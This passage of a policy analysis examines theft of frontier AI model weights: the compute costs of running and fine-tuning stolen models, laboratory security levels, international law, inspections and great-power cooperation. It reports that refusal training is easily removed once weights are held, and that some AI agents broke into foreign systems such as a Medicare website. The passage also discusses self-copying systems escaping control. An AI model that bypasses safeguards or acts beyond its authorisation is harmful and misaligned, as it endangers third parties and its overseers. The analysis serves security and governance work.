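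Many companies could afford these sums, and so could a rich gang. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for commercial use, according to the hosting company Northflank, but a gang could use fewer because it wouldn't have to serve thousands of customers.

A poorer thief could use a smaller model, but it would be less capable. The research institute imec gave several models the same 64 coding tasks in *How many devs can you fit on a GPU?*. A leading closed model solved 40. The largest open model matched it but needed a machine with eight B200 chips, while a model that fitted on a single chip solved only about a third of the tasks. But Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the leading models within a year.

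Software may be a greater obstacle than chips. The vLLM developers had to write new code for Kimi K3's unusual design, and an outside programmer then made part of it faster. Thieves of a secret model couldn't ask strangers for such help, so they would have to steal the laboratory's software too or write a replacement. A large state has the engineers to write one, but a gang might struggle for months.

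### Removing safeguards and improving the model

A thief with a private copy escapes the developer's monitoring and customer checks, so the only remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Anyone with the weights can often reverse that training easily, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI tested the hacking skills of two recent Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and their safeguards hardly interfered. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task but complied after a few more attempts.

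Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that developers could deter people from using stolen weights by announcing that the weights contain hidden backdoors. The announcement could be true or a bluff, but anyone who ran a stolen copy might expose themselves to attack. It might worry a cautious government, but a gang that wanted to use the model once might take the risk.

Changing a model takes more hardware than running it. Spheron, another company that rents out chips, estimates that light fine-tuning, which trains a small addition to the model, needs about 50 per cent more memory than running it. Full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, needs about four times as much memory as running the model. Kimi K3 takes about 6,060 gigabytes to run in the uncompressed format Spheron uses, so light fine-tuning would need about 114 H100s and full fine-tuning about 303. At Hyperstack's price of $2 per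 chip per hour, that is roughly $38,000 a week for light fine-tuning and $102,000 for full fine-tuning, not counting data and engineers.

Fine-tuning can make a model much better. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the developer, Z.ai, as saying that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all its gains came from post-training, the training that follows a model's expensive initial training. A thief could therefore improve B's model without repeating the initial training. However, Z.ai is an experienced laboratory, and a gang with the same weights would probably not do as well.

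Training a new model takes far more computing power than running a copied one. Epoch AI estimates that training Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is 6.6 × 10²⁵. If an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the 32 chips that run Kimi K3 would need about 14 years to train Kimi K2.5 and more than 160 years to train GPT-5. Training GPT-5 in 100 days would take about 19,000 chips.

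An intelligence recursion would also need many chips. Hyperstack's 32 chips could handle at most 49 requests at once. The recursion that Hendrycks and colleagues imagine has 10,000 AI researchers working at the same time. If each made one request at a time, the thief would need about 6,600 H100s, at around $115 million a year, plus more chips to train their successors. A large state could afford that many chips but would find them hard to hide.

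Chips are also scarce. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that the number of tokens AI companies could produce is growing three- or fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold. A gang could still get 32 chips, but a government that wanted thousands to run a stolen model might have to take them from its own AI companies.

A can still interfere with a large project, whether it belongs to B or to a thief. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that this would stop the project. B could rebuild a destroyed data centre, move the training elsewhere or spread it over several sites, but any of these would take time. The value of an attack after the theft therefore depends on how useful the delay would be.

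### How fast AI capabilities spread without theft

People other than the thieves will soon have a model like B's, because other companies train comparable models and publish the weights. In May 2026 Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI found that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines the results of many tests. The gap was 8 points, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months and about 7 points, so the gap has widened slightly.

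Estimates for hacking skills vary more. AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a US government evaluation, put the model about four months behind in hacking and six months behind overall. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind.

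The real gap could be nearly eight months rather than four. According to *How far behind are open models*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, private tests suggest that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. But the private testers often rent open models from other companies that may run them badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

AISI doesn't know whether open models will catch up as quickly with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April 2026 that made unusually large advances in hacking. The gap is also counted from when developers release their models, so if B keeps its system secret for six months before releasing it, open models could take ten months or more to catch up with what the thieves stole.

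If open models are four to eight months behind, stealing B's model mainly gives the thieves a head start. Suppose the danger from careless thieves is spread evenly over the two years after the theft, and an equally capable open model appears after six months. Three-quarters of the danger would then come from a period when the thieves could have downloaded the open model instead. In the earlier example with three careless thieves, a strike by A would no longer be worthwhile, even before the theft. With a gap of eight months, it would still be worthwhile, but only barely.

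For the same reason, delaying B's next model has limited value to A. Suppose sabotage delays B by a year, and open developers are normally six months behind B. If they don't depend on B's work, they will still publish an equally capable model six months after B's original completion date, and anyone will be able to use it six months before B finishes its own. If they make progress only by imitating B, the open model will arrive 18 months after the original date. If half of the delay carries over to them, it will arrive 12 months after that date.

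A would therefore need to know how much other developers learn from B, which is hard to measure. They can train on the answers of B's public models or hire B's engineers, but they also do their own research. B may also have competitors at home, in which case stopping the leading laboratory there would only put another in first place.

The forecast also assumes that developers will keep publishing their best models. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay was short, but it shows that a developer can hesitate to publish. Hendrycks and colleagues propose an international agreement not to publish the weights of models as capable as expert virologists. Such an agreement would make preventing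 theft more valuable, because thieves could no longer wait for a similar model to be published.

### What a delay is worth

A delay of a few months can still be useful if people use it to prepare. AISI regards the gap between closed and open models as preparation time. Defenders with access to the best closed models can look for and fix weaknesses before attackers can use equally capable models without safeguards. In the Firefox example, the browser's developers could reduce the danger by delivering fixes sooner after publishing them.

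Suppose an attack with B's next model would do 50 points of harm to A today and has a 20 per cent chance of happening. If defenders reduce the possible harm by a tenth each month, a four-month delay brings it down to about 33 points and lowers A's expected harm by about 3.4 points. This would justify covert sabotage that harms A by 2 points, but not a missile strike that harms it by 20. If defenders do nothing with the time, any attack comes four months later and does the same harm.

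Defenders can prepare for some dangers faster than others. Software companies can fix many flaws in four months, but a country is unlikely to build new vaccine factories in that time.

Sabotage can also hurt defenders, who benefit from having better models than attackers. B's next model might be the best tool for finding security flaws. If A delays it by a year while independent open developers keep working, attackers could get a stronger model before defenders do. A delay helps most when it slows everyone who might misuse the technology, and sabotaging one laboratory may not do that.

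Negotiating an agreement could be a better use of the time. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade states to accept inspections. To protect a project's secrets, they suggest that AI systems could inspect code inside its data centre and report only whether the project keeps to agreed limits. They also mention joint off-switches.

Four months is very little time to agree on such inspections, let alone build the technology for them. Sabotage could also make B less willing to talk, just as the strikes on Iran ended most inspections there. If B believes the threat, threatening sabotage during negotiations leaves B with more to lose than carrying it out would. Inspections of B's project also would not show what a gang was doing with its copy, so an agreement would have to cover chips outside B's laboratory.

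### Controls on chips

In his essay for MIRI, David Abecassis proposes earlier red lines on chip production and concentrated computing power. These would work best before a theft, because if B never trains the dangerous model, there are no weights to steal. He accepts that they would delay some of AI's benefits.

Such limits would not stop a thief from running the stolen model, but they would still make it harder to train a more powerful successor.

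Hendrycks and colleagues propose ways to control existing and upcoming chips. Sellers would need a licence that names the buyer, and companies would report every resale. Inspectors would check the chips' locations against these records. The chips could also estimate their own location by measuring how long signals take to arrive from several known points. The estimate would be accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, enough to show which country a chip is in. A chip that left its permitted area or failed to renew its authorisation could shut itself down.

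Other restrictions more directly target thieves who want to improve a stolen model. Chips could connect only to others on an approved list, which would make it difficult to assemble thousands of them secretly. They could also require permission to switch from running models to training them. A thief could then use the stolen model but not easily build a better one. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect these measures to stop all smuggling, and want them to supplement export controls.

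If Hyperstack's customers can rent 32 H100s, a gang could rent them under a false name instead of smuggling chips, unless the company checks its customers' identities. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would cover a cluster of this size, because its limit outside monitored facilities is 16 H100s. But a cluster of that size can do more as smaller models improve, so a fixed limit would protect against a particular capability for only a year or so.

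### Which dangers and holders A can still reach

After the theft, A has to choose its response according to who holds the model and what they might do with it.

| Holder | An attack with the existing model | Development of a much more powerful model |
|---|---|---|
| B | Threats of retaliation may prevent it | Sabotage can delay it while B needs large data centres |
| Another government | Threats may work if A knows who has the copy | Sabotage can delay it, and other countries can withhold chips |
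| A criminal or terrorist gang | Defences, and arrests if the police can find the gang | The gang probably lacks the chips, and controls can keep it that way |
| Anyone, after publication | Mainly defences | Large projects stay visible, but small improvements are easy to hide |

Sabotage appears only in the right-hand column, and only for governments. After criminals steal the model, A's remaining reason to attack B is to disrupt B's next project, which A may now expect to leak as well.

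Loss of control can occur in either column. B or a thieving state might lose control during a recursion, and A could still disrupt the recursion by cutting power to the data centre. A gang might instead give an ordinary stolen copy too much freedom on the internet. If the system only ran on the gang's 32 chips, anyone who found them could switch it off. If it copied itself to other people's computers first, A would face the same problem as with published weights, and would have no human thief left to arrest or threaten.

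## Weak security at a rival's laboratory as grounds for demands and threats

Nobody can take back stolen weights, so A wants B to secure its weights before they are stolen. In the earlier example with three careless thieves, better security was worth more to A than a strike. But B may think its security is already good enough, or suspect that A only wants to see inside its laboratory. A could ask for better security, claim a legal right to it, or threaten B with sabotage if security doesn't improve.

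### How well laboratories guard their weights

RAND ranks a laboratory's security on five levels, according to the strongest attackers the laboratory could probably keep out. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it takes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who pick targets at random | Good passwords, regular software updates |
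| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on monitored servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, well-financed terrorists, disloyal employees | Few people with access, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
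| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, strict limits on suppliers, eight independent layers |

The experts RAND interviewed largely agreed about the first two levels but not about the highest, SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a leading state's top-priority operation. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

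Laboratories don't publish their security levels, so outsiders have to estimate them. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at roughly SL3 in 2026. But the speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops.

Anthropic (2026), the American developer of the Claude models, says it activated stricter safeguards under its ASL-3 standard in May 2025. The standard does not aim to stop a government that specifically targets the company. Anthropic narrowed the standard further that month, so that it no longer covered threats from any sophisticated insider or from any employee working for a foreign state, whether willingly or under pressure. In February 2026 the company admitted that the safeguards it had once planned for more powerful models might be impossible without collective action.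 It now publishes security goals and grades its own progress towards them, but does not treat them as firm commitments.

According to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an essay written before that admission, Anthropic was the only developer that said it wanted to protect its weights from states. Google DeepMind's plans stopped at SL4, and OpenAI had not yet written its standard for high security. The essay judged that no company was on track to keep states out by the time AI greatly accelerated AI research.

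Intruders have got into leading laboratories. A hacker reportedly entered OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and learned private details of its technology. In April 2026 an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day of its limited release. The group could use the model, which is different from having its weights. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. No confirmed theft of a leading model's weights had become public by the end of 2025, and none seems to have become public in 2026.

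Much less information is available about Chinese laboratories. In January 2025 the security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database, open to anyone on the internet, that contained users' chat histories and secret keys. That was a basic mistake, but it doesn't show how well DeepSeek guards unreleased weights. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave DeepSeek a failing grade, along with the American company xAI and France's Mistral. But the index grades safety as a whole, so A could not use it as proof of weak security against theft.

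Guarding a model's weights is also useful only until its developer publishes them, as Chinese companies often do. A demand for better security would therefore matter only for models that a laboratory keeps private, or in the weeks before publication. Z.ai, for example, held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks.

### What international law requires of B

No treaty obliges a country to keep AI weights safe, so A would have to rely on the older and more general duty of a state not to knowingly let anyone use its territory to violate other states' rights. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) applied this duty in the *Corfu Channel* case in 1949, after mines in Albanian waters damaged two British destroyers and killed more than 40 sailors in 1946. The court ruled that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. Britain had no direct proof of what Albania knew, but the court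 accepted indirect evidence because Britain could not investigate freely on Albanian territory.

The duty can cover the conduct of private businesses. In the *Trail Smelter* case, fumes from a privately owned smelter in Canada damaged land in Washington State. An arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible, but said that such claims require serious harm, shown by clear and convincing evidence.

A could use these cases to argue that B's government must supervise a laboratory whose AI agents attack computers abroad, as an OpenAI agent did when it got into Australia's Medicare website. But A would still have to show that B's government knew about the attacks. DW reported that after the attack on Hugging Face, one of its founders suspected a leading laboratory because the attacking agent was so sophisticated. This suspicion did not identify the laboratory, and OpenAI itself took about a week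 to find out that the agent was its own.

The argument is weaker for theft. If a gang copies B's weights, B is a victim, and the gang may run its copy in another country. B's government can say it never knowingly allowed harm. A formal warning from A would make this defence harder to use later, so it could have some legal value even if B ignored it.

Governments also disagree about how far the duty applies to computers. In 2015 UN member states endorsed a voluntary norm against knowingly allowing cyberattacks from their territory, but Britain and Israel have since questioned whether a binding rule exists. In 2001 the UN's International Law Commission proposed broader duties to prevent harm across borders, but limited them to activities that cause harm through their physical consequences. That clearly covers a leak from a chemical plant, but probably not a stolen file that helps someone attack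 a hospital.

The law on nuclear materials is much stricter. Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every state to account for and secure materials that could be used in weapons of mass destruction. No resolution imposes a similar duty for model weights. Anthropic notes that California, New York and the European Union have begun to require leading developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. These rules give A no rights against B, but A could cite them as examples of what a careful government does.

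### What A may lawfully do if B refuses

A can usually refuse visas to B's researchers or stop selling B chips without making a legal case, provided no treaty forbids this. These measures may be slow, but they are much easier to defend than sabotage.

Countermeasures are normally illegal acts that a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law. Under the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility, state A may take them against state B only if B has actually broken a rule. A must first ask B to comply and, except in urgent cases, announce its plans and offer to negotiate. The action must be proportionate and as reversible as possible, and it must end when B complies. Covert sabotage fits these conditions badly, because A would be hiding its action from B and might do permanent damage. A's fear of a future theft from B's laboratory is also not enough by itself,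 because a countermeasure must respond to an existing breach.

Countermeasures cannot legally involve force. The UN Charter bans both using force and threatening it, except in self-defence or with the Security Council's permission. Guarding a laboratory badly is not an armed attack, so even a threat to bomb it would probably be illegal. The legality of a cyberattack is less clear and depends largely on how much damage it does.

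A might also plead necessity, which can excuse an illegal act if nothing else would protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. In a 1997 judgment about dams on the Danube, the ICJ said that a distant danger could count as imminent if it was certain to happen. Vergara defines pre-emption in a similar way, and A fails both tests because it is only guessing that a theft will occur. Necessity also can't excuse an illegal use of force.

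Even if A were right about B's failings, it would not be entitled to correct them itself. After the explosions in the Corfu Channel, the Royal Navy cleared the mines without Albania's consent. The court found Albania at fault for the explosions, but it also found that Britain had violated Albanian sovereignty by clearing the mines.

### Making a demand that B can meet

Threatening B to make it improve its security is compellence, the use of threats to make another state do something. Thomas Schelling introduced the term in *Arms and Influence* (1966) to distinguish it from deterrence, which uses threats to stop a state from acting. A deterrent threat can stand for decades, but a compellent threat needs a deadline, and the threatened government may lose face by giving way. Nuclear weapons don't seem to help much, since Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann found in *Nuclear Weapons and Coercive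 Diplomacy* (2017) that states with them were no better than others at forcing concessions.

If A demanded "adequate security", B wouldn't know what to do, and A could always say that B had not done enough. RAND's SL3 measures are a better basis for a demand. A could ask B to keep the weights in a few monitored places, limit access to an agreed number of people, and hire outside experts to try to break in. B could probably do much of this within months. Some SL5 measures would take years, and B's system is only six months from completion, so demanding SL5 would amount to demanding that B stop work.

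A and B could disagree about what even an SL3 demand requires. Some of the experts RAND consulted wanted access limited to the low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. RAND also says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a test of compliance. B would probably insist on the same rules for A's laboratories, so A could hardly demand SL4 while its own companies were at SL3.

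A also has to be able to check the result, and it would have to do so by examining the security measures themselves. For example, inspectors could count the places where B stores the weights and compare the list of authorised people with the access records. The absence of a known theft wouldn't be enough, because a theft may go undetected and an unguarded laboratory may escape one by luck.

B also has little reason to comply if it expects sabotage either way, as is true of threats against careless laboratories in general. A therefore has to promise to leave B's project alone if it is well secured, even if B is ahead, and B has to trust that promise.

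This demand has an advantage over most others because meeting it would make B stronger. Giving up territory makes a state easier to attack next time, but better security would make B harder to steal from and perhaps harder to sabotage. A would also be asking B to close gaps that A's own spies might be using. A government that only wanted to catch up with B would be unlikely to do that, so the demand is some evidence that A really fears misuse or loss of control. The evidence is much weaker if A also insists on sending its own inspectors, who could learn more than the spies did.

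### Can threats get inspectors into the laboratory?

Hendrycks and colleagues hope to win inspections by threatening sabotage. David Abecassis, in his essay for MIRI, calls this circular because the side making the threat needs the inspections to know when to act. His objection is especially strong when the demand is about security, since a badly protected laboratory can look exactly like a well-protected one.

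A could avoid part of the circle by threatening sabotage if B refuses inspectors, since a refusal is easy to see. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to be careful or careless. Covert sabotage would prevent 5 points of harm to A if B were careless and 1 point if B were careful, but would itself do A 3.5 points of harm. On average it prevents 3 points, so A has no reason to carry out the threat. But suppose careless laboratories refuse inspectors 90 per cent of the time, and careful ones 40 per cent. After a refusal, the chance that B is careless rises from 50 to 69 per cent. Sabotage then prevents about 3.8 points of harm on average, so A would be willing to carry it out even without information from spies.

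This works only if careful laboratories are more willing to admit inspectors than careless ones. If both refuse 90 per cent of the time, A learns nothing from a refusal and the threat is empty again. Even in the favourable case, nearly a third of the laboratories A would sabotage for refusing would be careful ones.

A careful laboratory may have good reasons to refuse a rival's demands. Katzke and Futerman describe research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare mainly because monitoring that reveals enough to confirm a state's compliance may also reveal enough to endanger that state. In related work, Vaynman and Tristan Volpe find that agreements are most likely to succeed when a technology's military uses are easy to tell from its civilian ones and the technology is not deeply embedded in a country's economy and armed forces.

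Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could detect a superintelligence project without learning much about B's military, because the project would need unusually large data centres, which B could keep apart from the computers that run its military AI. Their argument covers inspections that check whether such a project exists. A security inspection is more delicate, because a list of weaknesses in B's defences would be just as useful to a thief or to A's own saboteurs. B might accept inspectors from a country both sides trusted, who would tell A only whether the laboratory had passed.

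Abecassis warns that if A won access by threatening something unrelated to dangerous AI, it would need to scrutinize what it was shown especially closely, because B could show visitors a safe-looking laboratory and do the risky work elsewhere. He sees more promise in research on combining threats with rewards, including believable commitments to share the benefits of AI. A reward might persuade a careful laboratory that an inspection was worth the loss of privacy, which would also make a refusal more informative.

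### Security that hides the project

Suppose B agrees to all of A's demands and makes its laboratory as secure as possible. The new security keeps out A's spies as well as gangs, so A may now fear that B is hiding a bid for dominance or a dangerous experiment.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn against trying to keep a superpower's spies out, for several reasons. They say that at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies are Chinese nationals. A company that wanted to shut out Chinese intelligence might dismiss them, move everyone else to an isolated site and spend years closing every security gap. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would fail, drive talent abroad and make sabotage more likely. Building the data centre deep underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, and a rival could sabotage it during construction.

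Hendrycks and colleagues compare fortified data centres to missile defences in the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit these defences, because a country that could block retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues want similar understandings about data centres, and think that even rumours of heavy fortification could alarm a rival.

B can improve some of its security without hiding its project from A, for example by keeping fewer copies of its model weights or making employees use safer software. Security and transparency conflict more when B protects its research methods as well as its weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal a method. Protecting methods from the most capable states could require isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and limits on travel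 and communication. A laboratory worried about such leaks will not want to admit inspectors.

A might prefer moderate security, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose A would lose 20 points if a gang carried out a theft. Suppose also that there is a 10 per cent chance that B starts an intelligence recursion this year, and that A would lose 50 points if it failed to notice the recursion in time.

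| B's security | Chance of theft | Chance that A misses a recursion | A's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20% | 30% | 5.5 |
| SL3 | 5% | 40% | 3.0 |
| SL5 | 1% | 80% | 4.2 |
| SL5 with good inspections | 1% | 30% | 1.7 |

A gains if B improves its security to SL3, even though A then sees slightly less. If B went on to SL5 without inspections, A would be worse off than if B had stopped at SL3, because the small further fall in the risk of theft wouldn't make up for what A could no longer see. If B agreed to good inspections, SL5 would be the best outcome for both theft and recursion. So A should ask for inspections before B reaches SL5, while A's spies can still check some of what the inspectors report.

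Plans for very high security are already public. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out 43 requirements meant to protect AI data centres from the most capable states by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff because these need years of planning. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, from the Washington think tank IFP, proposes a national effort to reach this level in the United States. Companies may still fail to reach it by those dates.

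But a published timetable may create a deadline for rivals. If A expects to lose the ability to monitor and interfere with B's project in 2028, it may be tempted to act in 2027. This is the same problem as the shift in power described earlier, except that the change is in B's security. B could make the change less alarming by introducing inspections at the same pace. Keeping the timetable secret would probably be worse, since A might discover the construction and assume that the project was further along than it was.

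### Pakistan and the Khan network

The closest historical parallel is American pressure on Pakistan over its nuclear weapons. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, took designs for uranium centrifuges home from the Netherlands in the 1970s and later ran the laboratory that enriched uranium for Pakistan's bomb. From the late 1980s, he and his partners sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya, which also received a design for a bomb.

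| What the United States wanted | What it obtained |
|---|---|
| An end to Pakistan's bomb programme | Pakistan continued despite sanctions and tested bombs in 1998 |
| Action against two retired nuclear scientists who met Osama bin Laden in 2001 | Pakistan detained them and let Americans take part in the questioning, but never put them on trial |
| An end to Khan's sales | Pakistan removed him from his laboratory in 2001 and put him under house arrest in 2004 |
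| Direct questioning of Khan | Pakistan refused, but passed on written answers and gave international inspectors some centrifuge parts to examine |
| Access to nuclear weapons sites | Pakistan refused, but accepted American equipment and training |

The United States did best when it asked for something specific and had evidence. In September 2003 George Tenet, the head of the CIA, showed Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, drawings of Pakistani centrifuges that Khan had sold. The next month, American and European authorities stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Musharraf pardoned him the following day. American intelligence had already watched parts of the network for several years while the sales continued. A would face the same choice between acting and continuing to watch if its spies saw someone selling B's weights,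 because a warning might expose the spies.

Pakistan was also more willing to arrest people than to admit foreigners. Detaining Khan didn't weaken it against India, its main enemy, but showing Americans where it kept its weapons might have made the weapons easier to destroy. B might similarly dismiss a careless manager or restrict access to its weights while keeping every inspector out.

The leak came from Khan, the head of the laboratory, so better guards and fences would not have stopped it. He said in his confession that he had acted without the government's permission, but later withdrew this claim, and how much Pakistan's generals knew is still disputed. If B's own officials were selling its model weights, a demand that those officials protect the weights better would be useless.

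Iran and North Korea kept the technology they had bought after the sales were stopped. Investigators also found bomb designs on computers belonging to members of the network in Switzerland. The Swiss government destroyed the files, but because they were digital, nobody could be sure that no other copies existed.

American leverage over Pakistan depended on circumstances that A may not share. After the September 2001 attacks, Pakistan badly wanted American aid and goodwill. The United States also needed Pakistan's help in Afghanistan, which limited how hard it could push. Washington made Pakistan a major non-NATO ally a few months after Khan's pardon. China depends far less on American favour than Pakistan did, and the United States would have even less to gain from openly threatening it.

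Pressure may even have made Pakistan's weapons less secure. Jeffrey Goldberg and Marc Ambinder reported in *The Atlantic* in 2011 that Pakistan had begun moving nuclear weapons in ordinary vehicles on public roads because it feared the United States might try to seize them. Pakistan rejected the claim. If it was true, hiding the weapons from the Americans gave terrorists a better chance of stealing them. B could make a similar mistake by hiding spare copies of its model's weights from A in places with fewer guards.

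## Cooperation between great powers to keep stolen weights from terrorists and criminals

Two great powers, A and B, have opposite interests when A's spies try to steal B's model, but similar interests when a terrorist group tries to steal it. Suppose A gains 15 points and B loses 15 if A gets a copy, while each loses 20 if a group that might release a pathogen gets one. A can still want to steal the model itself while helping B protect it from the group.

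This shared interest is stronger for some dangers than for others. A contagious disease would probably reach both countries, and so might AI agents that spread across the internet. A gang that used a stolen model to blackmail American hospitals would harm only the United States, and Chinese officials might do little to stop it. Cooperation should therefore be easier against biological weapons than against ordinary hacking.

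Although they were rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to negotiate the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons because neither wanted dozens of nuclear states. In November 2026 the leaders of the United States, China and Russia pledged to discuss the same problem, according to Sputnik's *APEC Summit* (2026).

### Two games about rivalry and shared danger

Root's RAND game, in which the United States and China sabotage each other, is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by harming the other, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did.

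Suppose, for illustration, that each country gets 10 points if both cooperate and 5 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it gets 13 and the other gets 2. Each country gets 3 more points by sabotaging, whatever the other does, so both sabotage and get 5 instead of 10.

Repeated games often make cooperation easier, because a player who cheats can expect punishment in later rounds. In Root's game, repetition makes cooperation harder, possibly because a country with a large enough lead no longer has to fear punishment.

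Cooperation against proliferation becomes possible when Root adds risks that build up over time. Suppose each act of sabotage opens holes in the target's security that gangs can also use, which adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe in each of the next five years. If each country would lose 100 points in a catastrophe, one act of sabotage gives each of them an expected loss of about 5 points. That is more than the 3 points the saboteur gains, so both do better to stop. If the added danger lasted only two years, they would continue the sabotage.

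A second RAND study, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), examines speed instead of sabotage. In its model, two countries simultaneously choose between a normal pace and a faster one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them develops AGI and gets the larger payoff, but the other also benefits from using the technology. An accelerated project produces a riskier AGI.

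Suppose two countries are in an AI race in which the winner gets 60 points and the loser gets 20. A country that accelerates alone always wins. Otherwise each has an even chance, so each can expect 40 points if both hold back. Suppose also that the extra danger from acceleration lowers each country's score by the same amount whether one or both accelerate. If that amount is 10, accelerating alone brings 50 points, so both accelerate. If it is 30, accelerating alone brings only 30, so a country does better to hold back as long as its rival does too. But if the rival accelerates, a country can expect 10 points if it also accelerates and −10 if it holds back.

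A large shared danger therefore makes restraint possible but does not guarantee it, because each government also has to believe that the other sees the danger. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and judge the risks alike, which leaves out much of the real difficulty. They conclude that countries will keep racing until they find ways to coordinate based on common knowledge of the risks.

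The assumption that only one country develops AGI also leaves out theft. If the slower country could steal the model and get 40 points instead of 20, each country could expect 50 points from mutual restraint. A danger of just over 10 points would then be enough to make restraint stable, compared with just over 20 before. The danger would also be greater if hasty projects were easier for terrorists to rob. Both effects favour restraint, but the study examines neither.

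Terrorists appear in these games only as part of the risk, not as players, and the countries don't have to decide how much information to share to stop them.

### Possible joint measures

If thieves copy B's weights, B could begin by telling A. Software companies could then watch for new attacks, and companies that sell synthetic DNA could check their customers more carefully. In the earlier example, defenders reduced the harm an attack could do by a tenth each month. If they started two months late, an attack at any time after that would do about 23 per cent more harm.

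To warn A, B has to discover the theft and be able to reach someone in A's government at any hour. The warning reveals that B's security has failed and roughly what its system can do. It may also alert A's spies that a copy is for sale. A theft that nearly succeeded is even more awkward to report, because A might attack B before the thieves try again. B should therefore include in its report how it has fixed the weakness.

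The two governments could also share what they know about the thieves. In December 2017 Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, thanked Donald Trump for information from the CIA that helped Russia stop a planned attack in St Petersburg. In March 2024 the United States warned that extremists might attack concerts in Moscow. Putin publicly dismissed such warnings as blackmail, and three days later gunmen killed more than 140 people at a concert hall near the city. For a warning to help, the receiving government has to trust it. Sharing information also reveals part of what the sender's spies can see, although the sender can pass on a name or a server's location without explaining how it found out.

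Minimum security standards would require an agreed list of measures, such as RAND's SL3, and a way to check compliance. Since a rival's inspectors might learn too much, each government might at first inspect its own laboratories and exchange only the results. That would reveal less but also be less convincing. Gilad Abiri's opinion article in Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposes that the United States and China next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Rules for guarding weights would fit into such talks, but they would have to apply from the end of training, because weights can be stolen before release.

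Security standards bring the largest benefit where security is worst. Suppose two powers, A and B, have equally capable models, and gangs have a 2 per cent chance per year of stealing A's and a 10 per cent chance of stealing B's. The chance of at least one theft in a year is 11.8 per cent. If A halves its own risk, this falls to 10.9 per cent, but if B halves its risk, it falls to 6.9 per cent, so A would gain more by helping B improve its security than by improving its own.

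Tracking AI chips and who rents them would reveal how much computing power each country has, including some that its armed forces may use. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in its H20 chips, after American lawmakers called for location tracking. The United States also limits China's access to advanced chips to stay ahead of it. In November 2026 it tightened those limits, including on chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). China is unlikely to help build a tracking system that would also enforce those limits.

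A narrower system could leave out government computers and check only commercial customers. It would still help against gangs, which can run a stolen model on a few dozen rented chips.

Police could also work together to seize stolen copies. They would have to raid every location at nearly the same time, because one surviving copy is enough for the thieves to start again. In January 2021 authorities from eight countries took over the servers of Emotet, a criminal network of infected computers, but the network was active again by November.

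If A's police seize a gang's server that holds B's stolen model weights, A obtains B's model. B could give the police a digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file, so that they could recognise the weights and wipe them without studying them. The fingerprint would reveal nothing useful about the model, but it would no longer match if the thieves had changed even one number in the file. B would also still have to trust A not to keep a copy.

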